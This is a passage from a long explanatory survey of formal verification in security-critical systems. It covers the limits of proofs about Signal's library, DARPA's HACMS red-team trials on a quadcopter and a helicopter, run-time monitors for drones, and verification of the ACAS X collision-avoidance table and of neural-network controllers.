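Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* lists several limits. The proofs cover conversations between two people, but not group chats, accounts used on several devices, or some of the post-quantum guarantees. The team did not examine WhatsApp or Google Messages, so the result supports the design those apps share with Signal but not the code they run.

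The proofs also assume that the cryptographic routines underneath libsignal are secure and work as intended, relying on a contract for each routine instead of examining its code. Verified libraries could fill part of this gap. For example, Sun and colleagues used CryptoProver to verify the Curve25519 library that Signal uses. But they verified the Rust source, whereas AlphaProof Code starts from the binary. To join the two results, someone would have to show that the contracts match and that the compiler preserved the properties proved for the Rust code.

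Users also run binaries other than the one in the proof. The Signal app on an iPhone, for example, contains a different build of libsignal because iPhones do not run Linux. Frequent new releases change the binary as well. Sun and colleagues cite version 0.96.3, while *From Specs to Apps* (2026), a paper on models of Signal and WhatsApp published within weeks of theirs, cites version 0.88.1. Unless the agents can repair old proofs with little effort, the guarantee will soon apply to a version that few people use.

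The proof also doesn't cover the rest of the app. The code that displays messages can read the decrypted text, and if someone added a line there that copied the text elsewhere, every theorem about libsignal would still hold.

Ehren Kret, Signal's chief technology officer, welcomed the work as a significant expansion of earlier efforts. He speaks for the organisation whose code DeepMind verified, and Infobae and ETV Bharat quote no outside cryptographer in their coverage. DeepMind has published the specifications and proofs, so independent experts can now check whether the theorem statements are as strong as the announcement suggests.

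### Whether it was the first

ETV Bharat quotes Kohli and Chaudhuri as claiming that nobody, with or without AI, had previously verified "the implementation of a widely deployed protocol like this", which is hard to defend if taken literally. In 2013, Bhargavan, Fournet and colleagues published miTLS, a TLS implementation that worked with ordinary browsers and servers, along with a largely automated security proof in the computational model. In 2018, engineers from Amazon and Galois reported proofs about s2n, the TLS library that Amazon runs in production, including a proof that its handshake code follows the standard's message order. In 2019, researchers published LibSignal*, a verified implementation of the Signal protocol itself, which they compiled to run in web browsers.

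Each of these projects did less in some respect. miTLS was a reference implementation that few services adopted. The s2n handshake proof covered the order of messages but did not show that an attacker could learn nothing. LibSignal* was new code, written to suit the verification tools before PQXDH existed. None of the three projects verified machine code. DeepMind's claim is much more plausible if it means the first proof of security properties for the machine code of a messaging library already in wide use.

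## The HACMS drone and helicopter

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested whether verified software could keep attackers from taking over a vehicle. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it from August 2012 to April 2017. A red team (testers hired to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it) first broke into a drone and a helicopter. Researchers then rebuilt much of the software, and the red team tried again.

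Networked computers control most of what a modern vehicle does, so a software fault can give a remote attacker control of the brakes or steering. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers broke into a car in 2011 with a doctored song. It played normally on a PC, but in the car's CD player it overflowed a buffer and let the researchers run their own code. In 2015, two hackers disabled a Jeep's transmission on a highway, which led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles.

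### The vehicles before the programme

HACMS used vehicles in pairs. Every researcher could examine and change the first vehicle. The second was restricted, and engineers with access to it then applied the same methods there. For aircraft, the pair was a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter about 10 metres long that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* puts the cost of the aircraft project at 18 million dollars over four and a half years. Another team worked on a ground robot and a heavy army truck.

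Under the rules, attackers had complete knowledge of each vehicle, including its source code, but no physical access. DARPA focused on remote attacks because one attacker can use them against many vehicles at once. It also assumed that the hardware was correct.

The red team had six weeks for its first assessment. While the quadcopter was flying, the team connected to it, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. The team compromised Little Bird in less than an hour. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, blame configuration and memory faults in components from other suppliers. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the red team reached Little Bird's flight-control computer, although Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could hack the helicopter.

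### Rebuilding the quadcopter

The quadcopter originally ran one large program, so an attacker who broke into any part could reach the rest. The researchers rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code. In the new version, called the SMACCMcopter, a flight computer keeps the aircraft stable, while a separate mission computer handles the radio, the route and the camera.

The seL4 kernel divides the mission computer into two partitions. One holds the critical code, including everything that communicates with the ground station. The other runs unmodified Linux and a vision program that finds objects of a chosen colour in the camera's pictures. The researchers deliberately included this unverified software because people upgrading a real vehicle can rarely afford to replace all its software.

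The researchers used AADL, a language for modelling components and their connections, to specify which parts of the system could communicate. If the model shows no connection between two components, no data should pass between them. seL4 enforces this while the system runs by letting each component use only the connections for which it holds capabilities.

A tool called AGREE then reasons about the whole system from a contract for each component. Suppose, for example, that:

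1. the decryption component passes on a message only if it is authentic;
2. the command handler accepts messages only from the decryption component;
3. the flight computer accepts commands only from the command handler.

It follows that every command reaching the flight computer is authentic. AGREE uses an SMT solver to check arguments like this one, including those about how components change over time, and gives a counterexample if the conclusion does not follow. It assumes that the lowest-level components meet their contracts, so engineers have to establish this in some other way. Cofer and colleagues mention testing and model checking, which explores a component's possible states exhaustively. If a contract has only been tested, any conclusion that depends on it also relies on those tests.

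The researchers wrote the flight software in Ivory, a restricted language that compiles to C. Arrays in Ivory have a fixed length, pointers are never null, and a program cannot do arithmetic on pointers or request new memory while it runs. These rules prevent memory errors in every Ivory program, so no program needs its own proof of memory safety. Programmers use an extension called Tower to describe the tasks that run at the same time and how they communicate. Tower then generates the C code that connects the tasks and an AADL model of them.

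On the flight computer, this code runs on eChronos, a small operating system for processors without memory protection. Because the hardware cannot stop one task from overwriting another's data, Ivory's restrictions are especially important there.

Finally, a build tool generated the complete system from the AADL model and the components. The researchers verified the code it uses for communication between seL4 components, but most of the tool was unverified. A mistake in the tool could therefore create a connection that is not in the model.

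### Retrofitting the helicopter

Little Bird was harder to rebuild from scratch. Its mission computer ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux, and its flight computer ran another 20,000 lines of C. Boeing's engineers first put seL4 underneath the existing Linux system, which kept running as before. They then moved critical functions out of Linux and into new components written in Ivory. In the last phase, they replaced parts of the flight computer's software.

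One of the new components checks whether a ground station is allowed to give the orders it sends. Little Bird follows STANAG 4586, a NATO standard that lets any compliant ground station control any compliant drone. One station might have permission to turn the camera but not to change the route. The researchers modelled these rules in AGREE and verified that the helicopter acts only on messages from a station with the necessary permission.

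Fisher and colleagues compare this approach to making an old building resistant to earthquakes, where workers raise the building, replace the foundations and put the original structure back on top. Engineers can protect an existing system without rewriting all of it if they can separate the critical parts from the rest. That separation takes work. Little Bird's mission software was initially a single body of code, and putting seL4 beneath it could not protect one part of that code from another.

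The retrofit did not noticeably affect the helicopter's performance, and the safety pilot felt no difference in handling. The helicopter flew with the new software 18 months earlier than planned. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, opens with a February 2017 flight near Mesa, Arizona, in which the safety pilot never touched the controls.

### What the proofs cover

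HACMS produced guarantees of very different strengths for different parts of the two aircraft.

| Part | What the researchers established |
|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | functional correctness |
| Little Bird's geofence and its check for being on the ground | functional correctness |
| eChronos, on the quadcopter's flight computer | certain properties of the code, by model checking |
| Flight and communication code written in Ivory | memory safety |
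| Build tool | correctness of the communication code for seL4 only |
| VxWorks, the commercial operating system on Little Bird's flight computer | nothing |
| Linux and the camera software | nothing |

The researchers also proved three properties of the quadcopter as a whole in the first phase, before it carried Linux. It was memory-safe, it discarded every malformed or unauthenticated message, and its motor controller would eventually act on any valid message the quadcopter received. The third property sets no deadline for acting on a message, and it does not cover messages that never arrive because someone is jamming the radio.

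The geofence is a run-time monitor, a simple component that checks another component's outputs during operation and overrides any it cannot verify as safe. It stops other software from flying the aircraft out of a permitted area, whether the cause is an attack or an ordinary bug. The much larger route-planning software therefore needs no proof to keep the aircraft inside that area.

Neither Fisher and colleagues nor Cofer and colleagues report any proof about the control laws, the formulas that turn measurements of position and tilt into commands for the motors or rotors. Suppose the quadcopter tips to the right and must speed up its right-hand motors to level out. If a programmer had reversed a sign in the control law, the quadcopter would slow those motors instead and flip over. The code would still be memory-safe and reject every forged message.

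Ruling out such a mistake requires proving a closed-loop property, which describes how a controller and the physical system it steers behave together over time. One such property is that the aircraft always returns to level flight after a gust below a certain strength. To prove this, engineers need equations for the aircraft's motion as well as a model of its software. Boeing rewrote the outer loops of Little Bird's control laws in Ivory, which ruled out memory errors but did not show that the formulas were right. The evidence for the formulas came from flight tests.

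The helicopter's hardware made VxWorks a necessary compromise. Cofer and colleagues considered it acceptable because the flight computer communicates with the outside world only through the mission computer, which runs seL4.

DARPA's statement that the red team was "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in its partition leaves out two caveats about the kernel. The quadcopter ran Linux as a virtual machine on a 32-bit Arm processor, which normally means using seL4 in hypervisor mode, which still has no integrity or confidentiality proof. Linux also had access to drivers for the camera and Wi-Fi hardware, so the kernel's assumption about devices that write directly to memory matters here too.

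### The red team tries again

The red team assessed the aircraft at the end of each 18-month phase. It had the source code, the binaries and the design documents, and Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that team members also took part in design meetings. The table also includes a public event that DARPA held four years after the programme ended.

| Assessment | Aircraft | Starting point | Result |
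|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | both | remote | red team took control |
| Phase 1 | quadcopter | remote | no break-in |
| Phase 2 | both | remote, then full control of Linux | no remote break-in and no escape from Linux |
| Phase 3 | both | remote, or from non-critical parts on board | no exploitable flaw in the rebuilt software |
| DEF CON, 2021 | quadcopter, unable to fly | open to conference visitors | nobody took control |

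Phase 2 was the most demanding test of the architecture. After failing to get in by radio, the red team received administrator rights inside the Linux partition, where it could run any code. It had six weeks, as in the baseline test and phase 1. The team could wreck the vision program but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. It also attacked from inside the quadcopter during a flight. The vision program stopped working, but everything needed for flight continued normally.

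At the end of the programme, the researchers repeated the experiment on Little Bird in flight. DARPA reports that two test pilots were on board and that its team was confident enough to risk their lives. DARPA's account is somewhat dramatic, because the safety pilot could switch off the autonomous functions and take over, as Cofer and colleagues explain.

Cofer and colleagues describe two of the attacks on the helicopter in flight. In one, a compromised maintenance device plugged into the USB socket normally used for logging data released a virus that tried to spread through the mission computer and disable the camera. In the other, malicious code hidden in the camera software tried to change the route and send the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. Both attacks failed. These were demonstrations of particular attacks, so they tested much less than six weeks of free searching did,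 but they covered two threats that the original rules had excluded, a dishonest maintenance worker and a corrupted supplier.

In August 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a large hacking conference in Las Vegas, and invited visitors to attack it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that people could still break into the camera software but nobody took over the aircraft. A video at the event showed attackers exploiting the same weakness in a conventional design. They entered through the camera, overwrote the encryption keys for the radio link and flew the drone to their own base. On the rebuilt version, the operator could simply restart the camera's virtual machine.

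### What a failed attack can show

The magazine called the quadcopter's software "unhackable". Gernot Heiser wrote in *seL4 defeats DEF CON hackers* (2021) that seL4 had beaten the hackers "comprehensively". DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* goes further, claiming that a proof that software does what it should, and nothing it should not, "implies someone cannot hack it".

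A failed attack is a kind of test, and tests can miss flaws. A red team with a 63% chance of breaking in at each assessment would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. Three failures therefore cannot rule out a fairly high chance of success. The HACMS assessments are weaker evidence still, because the same team carried out all of them, so they were not independent. The DEF CON result is also weaker evidence than readers of the headlines might think. Neither the magazine nor Heiser reports how many people tried or for how long, and anyone who found a valuable flaw might have kept it quiet.

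The comparison with the baseline is better evidence. The same team broke into the original vehicles easily, then failed against the rebuilt ones despite knowing them thoroughly. But the researchers changed many things at once. The original quadcopter's radio link was unencrypted, for example, so good encryption, even without any proof, would have stopped one way of hijacking it. HACMS had no third group of vehicles rebuilt just as carefully, with encryption and separate partitions, but without formal methods. Its results show that the whole package worked against this red team, but not how much of the improvement came from the proofs.

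With full access, the red team could also look for places where the proofs' assumptions did not hold. In its final report, the team called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack" and found no memory corruption or failure of isolation in the verified components it assessed. This is a strong result, but a good deal more modest than "unhackable". Kathleen Fisher, who had managed HACMS and later led the DARPA office responsible for such work, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's 2025 article *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* that with formal methods in place, "a skilled, well-resourced adversary can probably still break in", though with much more difficulty.

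### Harmful commands, false readings and mistakes

The HACMS requirements treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues chose this because the designers of a military drone cannot know in advance what its operators will need to do. They acknowledged that there is no straightforward defence against an attacker who takes over an authorised user's identity.

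Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, examine what an attacker could do from that position. In a stealthy attack, every message is authentic and well formed, but the commands cause harm. Their examples come from MAVLink, a widely used drone protocol with more than 300 commands:

- The documentation for ArduPilot, a popular autopilot, rules out opening the parachute while the drone is climbing. The software did not check, so an attacker could open it anyway.
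- In PX4, another autopilot, the ground station can raise the limit on how fast the drone may pitch from 220 degrees per second to 1,800. With certain other settings high, a rate of 221 was enough to cause a crash.
- A ground station announces how many waypoints it will send. Some software mishandles a different number and may later follow waypoints that the operator thought were gone.

The third example is an incident that involved no attacker. A pilot resent some waypoints, got error messages and uploaded a second mission. Partway through that mission, the drone began to behave as though it were flying the first. Authentication does not help here, because the commands came from the authorised pilot.

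Amorim and colleagues combined seL4's isolation with DATUM, a run-time monitor that checks commands against rules about their values, their order and the drone's state. Without isolation, an attacker who controlled the network software could send commands that bypass the monitor. In simulation, DATUM detected all three attacks. With the PX4 autopilot, isolation raised the average message delay from 1.0 to 6.7 milliseconds, and the monitor added only about a quarter of a millisecond.

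The monitor enforces only the rules that somebody has written, and the researchers tested it on the same three attacks that had motivated those rules. Some rules would also forbid useful actions, such as a skilled pilot opening the parachute early to slow a drone before a head-on collision. Amorim and colleagues let engineers adjust the rules to suit their operators, so someone has to decide whether allowing an action is riskier than forbidding it.

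Proofs about software also do not prevent false sensor readings. Suppose a geofence lies 1,000 metres from base, and an attacker broadcasts fake satellite signals that make the drone appear 300 metres closer to base than it is. The geofence will act when the drone is really 1,300 metres away. It has still met its specification, which refers to the computed position, and the receiver has processed the fake signal correctly. To deal with this attack, engineers need an independent measurement or a specification that allows for errors in the position.

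### From HACMS to the Reaper

The quadcopter's software is open source, but Amorim and colleagues note that its autopilot never became widely used. The methods spread further, and DARPA reports applying HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. *CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) summarises several successor programmes that DARPA funded. CASE built tools for designing security into a system from the start. SafeDocs dealt with the code that reads incoming data, V-SPELLS with updating large old programs, and AMP with repairing programs whose source code has been lost. PROVERS aims to make formal methods usable by ordinary engineers.

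In a 2024 test under AMP, the US Army applied these methods to the MRZR, a light vehicle. Mills and colleagues report that a red team that had hacked the vehicle could not make it do anything its operator had not approved. They still warn that formal methods are "not a silver bullet".

On 17 June 2025, the US Air Force and DARPA announced that they would use formal methods on the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone made by General Atomics. The Reaper project was the first of four planned in a programme called the Resilient Software Systems Capstone. The others involve the Army, the Navy, and NASA together with the Space Force. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) gives each project about 24 months. The agency hopes to improve security and shorten the testing of software upgrades, which can take 12 to 18 months on older weapon systems.

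Unlike in HACMS, engineers on the Reaper project will run the tools on past versions of the aircraft's software, from the user interface to the flight-control commands, to see whether the tools find flaws better than conventional testing does. In 2017, Fisher and colleagues advised against verifying existing code, because it is easier to develop a program and its proof together. The project will test whether newer tools have made that advice less important. The Air Force chose the Reaper partly because it expected fewer technical and cultural obstacles there, so a good result may not carry over to every other weapon.

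Results are not yet available. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes the projects' aims but reports no findings. *Provable Security*, a Pentagon presentation from May (Shull, 2026), lists the projects as running until 2028 and includes nothing about how the Reaper work has gone. Forrest Shull, who directs the Pentagon's work on advanced computing and software, counts more than 20 successful transfers of DARPA's tools to military programmes. He also lists reasons the tools have not spread further: too few trained people, the belief that formal methods cost too much, no clear policy that rewards their use, and difficulty fitting them into normal development. A Senate committee has told the Pentagon to produce a strategy for moving the research into production.

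Part of Shull's answer is a five-level scale that lets a contract require less than full proof. Level 1 requires an automatically extracted description of the system's architecture. Level 2 adds descriptions of the valid inputs at every interface, and level 3 adds a certificate of memory safety. Level 4 requires proofs of stated properties, and level 5 requires functional correctness specifications with proofs of security against a defined attacker. The HACMS aircraft would not fit a single level, because most of their flight code reached level 3 while the kernel beneath the mission software came much closer to level 5. In the summer of 2026, DARPA was still gathering views on how to match such levels to missions and budgets, through a request for information called *Levels of Resilience through Formal Methods* (2026).

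## Aircraft collision avoidance, from a table to neural networks

HACMS did not prove that an aircraft's control decisions were right. Researchers have tried to do so for ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. ACAS X looks up its decisions in a large table. An experimental version for drones used neural networks instead, so comparing the two shows what changes when a learned component (one whose behaviour comes from training on data) replaces a conventional one.

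### How the table works

Large airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which the US Federal Aviation Administration began developing after a series of collisions in the 1970s. ACAS X, its intended successor, is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which another aircraft, the intruder, comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically (about 150 and 30 metres).

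Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* that the version for large aircraft gives only vertical advice. For encounters with a single intruder, it can issue 16 advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", and can also report that the aircraft is clear of conflict.

The designers set a large penalty for a near-collision and a small one for each advisory, since pilots will not accept a system that constantly interrupts them. An optimisation program then calculated the expected score of every action in every state, accounting for what might happen later in the encounter. Nobody wrote rules for choosing between the actions.

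Suppose the system loses 1 point for a near-collision and 0.01 for issuing an advisory. If the chance of a near-collision is 3% without an advisory and 0.5% with a climb, the expected score is −0.03 for giving no advisory and −0.015 for advising a climb, so the system advises a climb. If the chances are 1% and 0.2%, the expected scores are −0.01 and −0.012, so the system gives no advisory, even though climbing would be safer.

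The table stores scores for about 648 billion combinations of seven quantities, including the distance between the aircraft, their closing speed and their climb rates. When the actual values fall between these combinations, ACAS X takes a weighted average of the surrounding scores.

### Proving where an advisory is safe

The table is too big to analyse directly with a theorem prover, so Jeannin and colleagues instead worked out a safe region for each advisory, meaning the positions and speeds from which following that advisory always prevents a near-collision. The regions do not depend on the table, so engineers can reuse them for later versions of it.

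For example, suppose two aircraft approach each other head-on, both flying level at the same altitude, and ACAS X advises a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model requires the pilot to accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, which is about 8.05 feet per second squared. The aircraft reaches the required rate after 3.1 seconds. From then on, its height gain after t seconds is at least

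25t − 25²/(2 × 8.05) ≈ 25t − 38.8 feet.

It therefore needs about 5.55 seconds to gain 100 feet. If the aircraft are closing at 800 feet per second, they must be more than 800 × 5.55 + 500 = 4,940 feet apart when the pilot starts to respond. ACAS X allows the pilot five seconds to react. If the aircraft flies level during that time, the required distance rises to 8,940 feet.

The theorem also covers pilots who climb harder than necessary, and any sequence of advisories that are each safe when issued. Jeannin and colleagues proved it in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that combine programs with differential equations. The proofs use Mathematica for some of the algebra, so Mathematica is part of the trusted base.

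The model assumes that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, that the intruder never changes its climb rate, and that the pilot follows the advice. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) later relaxed the restrictions on the intruder in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, which treats the encounter as a game between two independent players.

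### Where the table's advice fell outside the safe regions

Jeannin and colleagues then compared the safe regions with version 13 of the table, which took about eight days on 480 processor cores. They first looked at about 196 billion states in which no advisory was yet in force. In about 15 billion of them, or 8%, the table chose an advisory outside its safe region although another advisory would have been inside. In another 10 to 13 billion states, no advisory met the conditions.

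These numbers overstate the danger. ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later if necessary, which is how the full system resolved many of the encounters. The researchers therefore proved larger regions safe, counting states from which a later advisory can still prevent a near-collision. Between 32 million and 899 million states fell outside these regions despite having a better choice available, depending on how quickly and how hard the pilot was assumed to manoeuvre. Some of these may also be harmless, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary.

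Other states revealed real problems. In one, the aircraft was climbing at 33 feet per second towards an intruder 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet higher, which was descending at 25 feet per second. They were closing at 200 feet per second. If both had kept their speed and direction, the aircraft would have passed 560 feet above the intruder 20 seconds later. The table advised the pilot not to climb. A pilot who obeyed immediately would level off about 70 feet above the starting altitude, and the intruder would pass only about 30 feet overhead. Unless a later advisory corrected the first, ACAS X would have caused a near-collision. The system's developers had independently found the problem in simulations and were already working on a fix.

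The comparison covered only the stored points and assumed perfect knowledge of where both aircraft were. Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test and not a verification of the table, because they had no guarantee for the averaged scores between those points.

### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, gives horizontal advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its table needs more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype whose 45 networks together need less than 3 megabytes.

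Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for the advisories, and the lowest score wins. In between are six layers containing 300 units in total. Each unit adds up weighted values from the layer before, adds a constant, and applies the function

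ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A unit is active if z is positive and inactive if z is negative, in which case it outputs 0.

Engineers can check a table one entry at a time, and a wrong entry affects only the states around it. A network has no entries to check, and changing one weight can alter the scores across the whole input space, so retraining it to correct one mistake may introduce another elsewhere. A trained network also only approximates the table. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that these tests cannot rule out bad advice at inputs nobody tried.

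### A worked example of bounds and splitting

Like an SMT solver, a verifier for neural networks searches for an input that violates the desired property. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two units, and the output

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x).

Suppose the property is y ≤ 0.6. The simplest method follows the range of each value through the network. Both x − 0.5 and 0.5 − x lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 0.5, and their sum is at most 1. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property, because the method does not account for both units depending on the same x, which prevents them from both being large.

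The verifier can split the problem at x = 0.5. If x ≤ 0.5, the first unit outputs 0 and y = 0.5 − x, which is at most 0.5. If x ≥ 0.5, the second unit outputs 0 and y = x − 0.5, which is again at most 0.5. The two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 0.5 for all of them and the property holds.

A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. For the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most combinations never arise, but Katz and colleagues proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete. They showed how to turn any formula from 3-SAT, a well-known hard logic problem, into a ReLU network. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

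### What Reluplex proved

Reluplex avoids most splits. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, by letting the input and output of a ReLU temporarily violate the ReLU function. It repairs these violations one at a time and splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Often, it had to split only about 10% of the units.

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. One is that a network never reports "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead, and they proved it for all 42 networks they checked. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and timed out on four, after about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits. It also timed out trying to prove that one network never advises a strong turn when the vertical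 separation is large.

Two properties turned out to be false. One failed because a network gave advice that differed from the table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. Thirty-five networks violated the other property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice when the intruder is distant and slow. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so the fault was in the specification.

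Reluplex was a large advance in 2017, when general-purpose SMT solvers could barely handle these networks. It solved each of eight simple test problems in under two minutes, while Z3 solved none of them within four hours each.

### Local, regional and closed-loop properties

The results above are input–output properties, which cover every input in a region. Local robustness is a narrower property. It means that a small change to one particular input x₀ does not change the answer:

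if every component of x differs from x₀ by at most δ, the advisory for x is the same as for x₀.

Katz and colleagues tested the robustness of one ACAS Xu network at five points. At one of them, a change of up to 0.05 in each input could alter the advisory, but a change of up to 0.025 could not. Proofs take much longer when larger changes are allowed. At another point, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. Testing five points also leaves almost all of the input space unchecked. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness, which covers all inputs at once, only for small networks.

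None of this shows that the aircraft avoid each other. Suppose a network alternates between "strong left" and "strong right" every second when an intruder is straight ahead. It never outputs "clear of conflict", so it satisfies the property Katz and colleagues proved, but the drone flies almost straight into the intruder. To rule this out, engineers need to prove a closed-loop property that includes the motion of both aircraft.

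### Bound propagation and branching

Most of the leading verifiers now use a better way of calculating bounds. Instead of a range for each unit, they keep a linear formula in terms of the inputs. In the example above, z lies between −0.5 and 0.5 for both units, and on that range ReLU(z) never exceeds z/2 + 0.25. Adding the two bounds gives

y ≤ (x − 0.5)/2 + 0.25 + (0.5 − x)/2 + 0.25 = 0.5.

The terms in x cancel, so the verifier proves the property without splitting. The straight line is still only an approximation. At x = 0.5 it gives a bound of 0.5, although y is 0. If a later layer depended on y being small there, the verifier would have to split.

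Modern tools therefore combine the two techniques. They calculate linear bounds, stop if these prove the property, and otherwise split the problem and try again on each part. Graphics processors can handle many parts at once. The tool α,β-CROWN, whose developers are based at the University of Illinois, also adjusts the slopes of the lines to make the final bound as tight as possible.

It came first in the 2026 edition of an annual contest, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, was largely the work of Claude Code, an AI coding agent that Vibecheck's developers directed for two months. The contest is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25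 sets of problems, and the 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 sets.

The ACAS Xu networks remain among the problems. Tools now get 116 seconds for each of 186 checks, some of which originally took days or never finished. Other networks in the 2026 contest are much larger:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | safety conditions hold for every state within set limits |
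| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | suitable advisories throughout a region |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | the label stays the same if every pixel value changes by at most 1/255 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | the label stays the same if selected pixels change |

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems change only one pixel, so most of the network's units may stay in the same state throughout. A property that covers a large region of inputs can be much harder to prove, even for a network a thousand times smaller. A network's inclusion in the contest also does not mean that any tool solved every problem. VGG-16 is also much smaller than a large language model.

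Scaling verification is still difficult for networks trained specifically to be verifiable. Ladner and colleagues report results for α,β-CROWN on one such network, which classifies small photographs. The network labelled 85% of 10,000 test images correctly, but the tool could prove robustness for only 60%. On 14% of the images, the tool reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

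Many verification algorithms treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100 million therefore changes nothing, and

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0.

Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1. So two processors that add the same values in a different order can get different results from the same network. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change the advisory when two scores are almost equal. The midpoint example had the same kind of gap, where a proof about whole numbers did not hold for 32-bit integers.

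The gap caused scoring problems in the competition. Under earlier rules, a counterexample could violate the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample had to satisfy the input constraints exactly. The organisers then ran the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output met the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the result no longer counted against a tool that had proved the property. The new rules make the scoring reproducible, though Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on numerical details.

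The verifier itself can make errors. Katz and colleagues monitored rounding errors in Reluplex but said this did not guarantee correct results. PyRAT's developers claim their tool, which came third in 2026, accounts for rounding when run on an ordinary processor. Verifiers can also have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no equally simple check for the answer "the property holds". The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and some of its problems have answers known in advance or deliberately hidden counterexamples. These measures expose faulty tools, but they do not check each step of a proof as Lean or Isabelle does.

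### A closed-loop proof for a neural controller

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) combine the two kinds of proof in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They begin with a control envelope, which describes every action that is safe in each state. A proof in KeYmaera X shows that a controller that always stays within the envelope is safe forever. A neural network verifier then shows that the network never leaves the envelope.

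A simplified version of their cruise-control example shows how this works. A car is p metres behind another and closing at v metres per second. It can reduce v by at most B metres per second every second, and its controller acts every T seconds. The car can still avoid a crash as long as

p > v²/(2B).

The invariant is that the gap p exceeds the braking distance v²/(2B). Full braking preserves it. Coasting for one interval T uses up vT metres, so the envelope allows coasting only if p − vT > v²/(2B). With v = 10, B = 5 and T = 0.5, the invariant requires a gap of more than 10 metres, and coasting requires more than 15. If the gap is between 10 and 15 metres, the car has to brake.

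Let g(s) be the network's action in state s. The verifier has to prove, for every s:

if s satisfies the invariant, the envelope allows g(s).

This is an input–output property, so the verifier does not need to simulate the car's motion; the envelope's proof already accounts for the physics. Since every allowed action preserves the invariant, the guarantee has no time limit. The argument is a refinement, like the one that connects seL4's C code to its specification. The same condition could also be checked at run time, but Teuber and colleagues prove it before the controller runs.

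The condition contains v², but standard network verifiers handle only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose each curve between straight lines and pass the linear problem to an existing tool. If that tool finds a counterexample, they check the surrounding region against the original curve. Within a small enough region, every ReLU stays either active or inactive, so the network reduces to a single linear formula and the exact check is manageable.

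### Results for collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to research networks that imitate the vertical version of ACAS X, using the safe regions from Jeannin and colleagues as the envelope. Each previous advisory has its own network, with 270 ReLUs. The analysis covered intruders in level flight, between 6 and 40 seconds before the closest approach.

| Previous advisory | Result | Unsafe regions | Hours |
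|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | safe | none | 0.28 |
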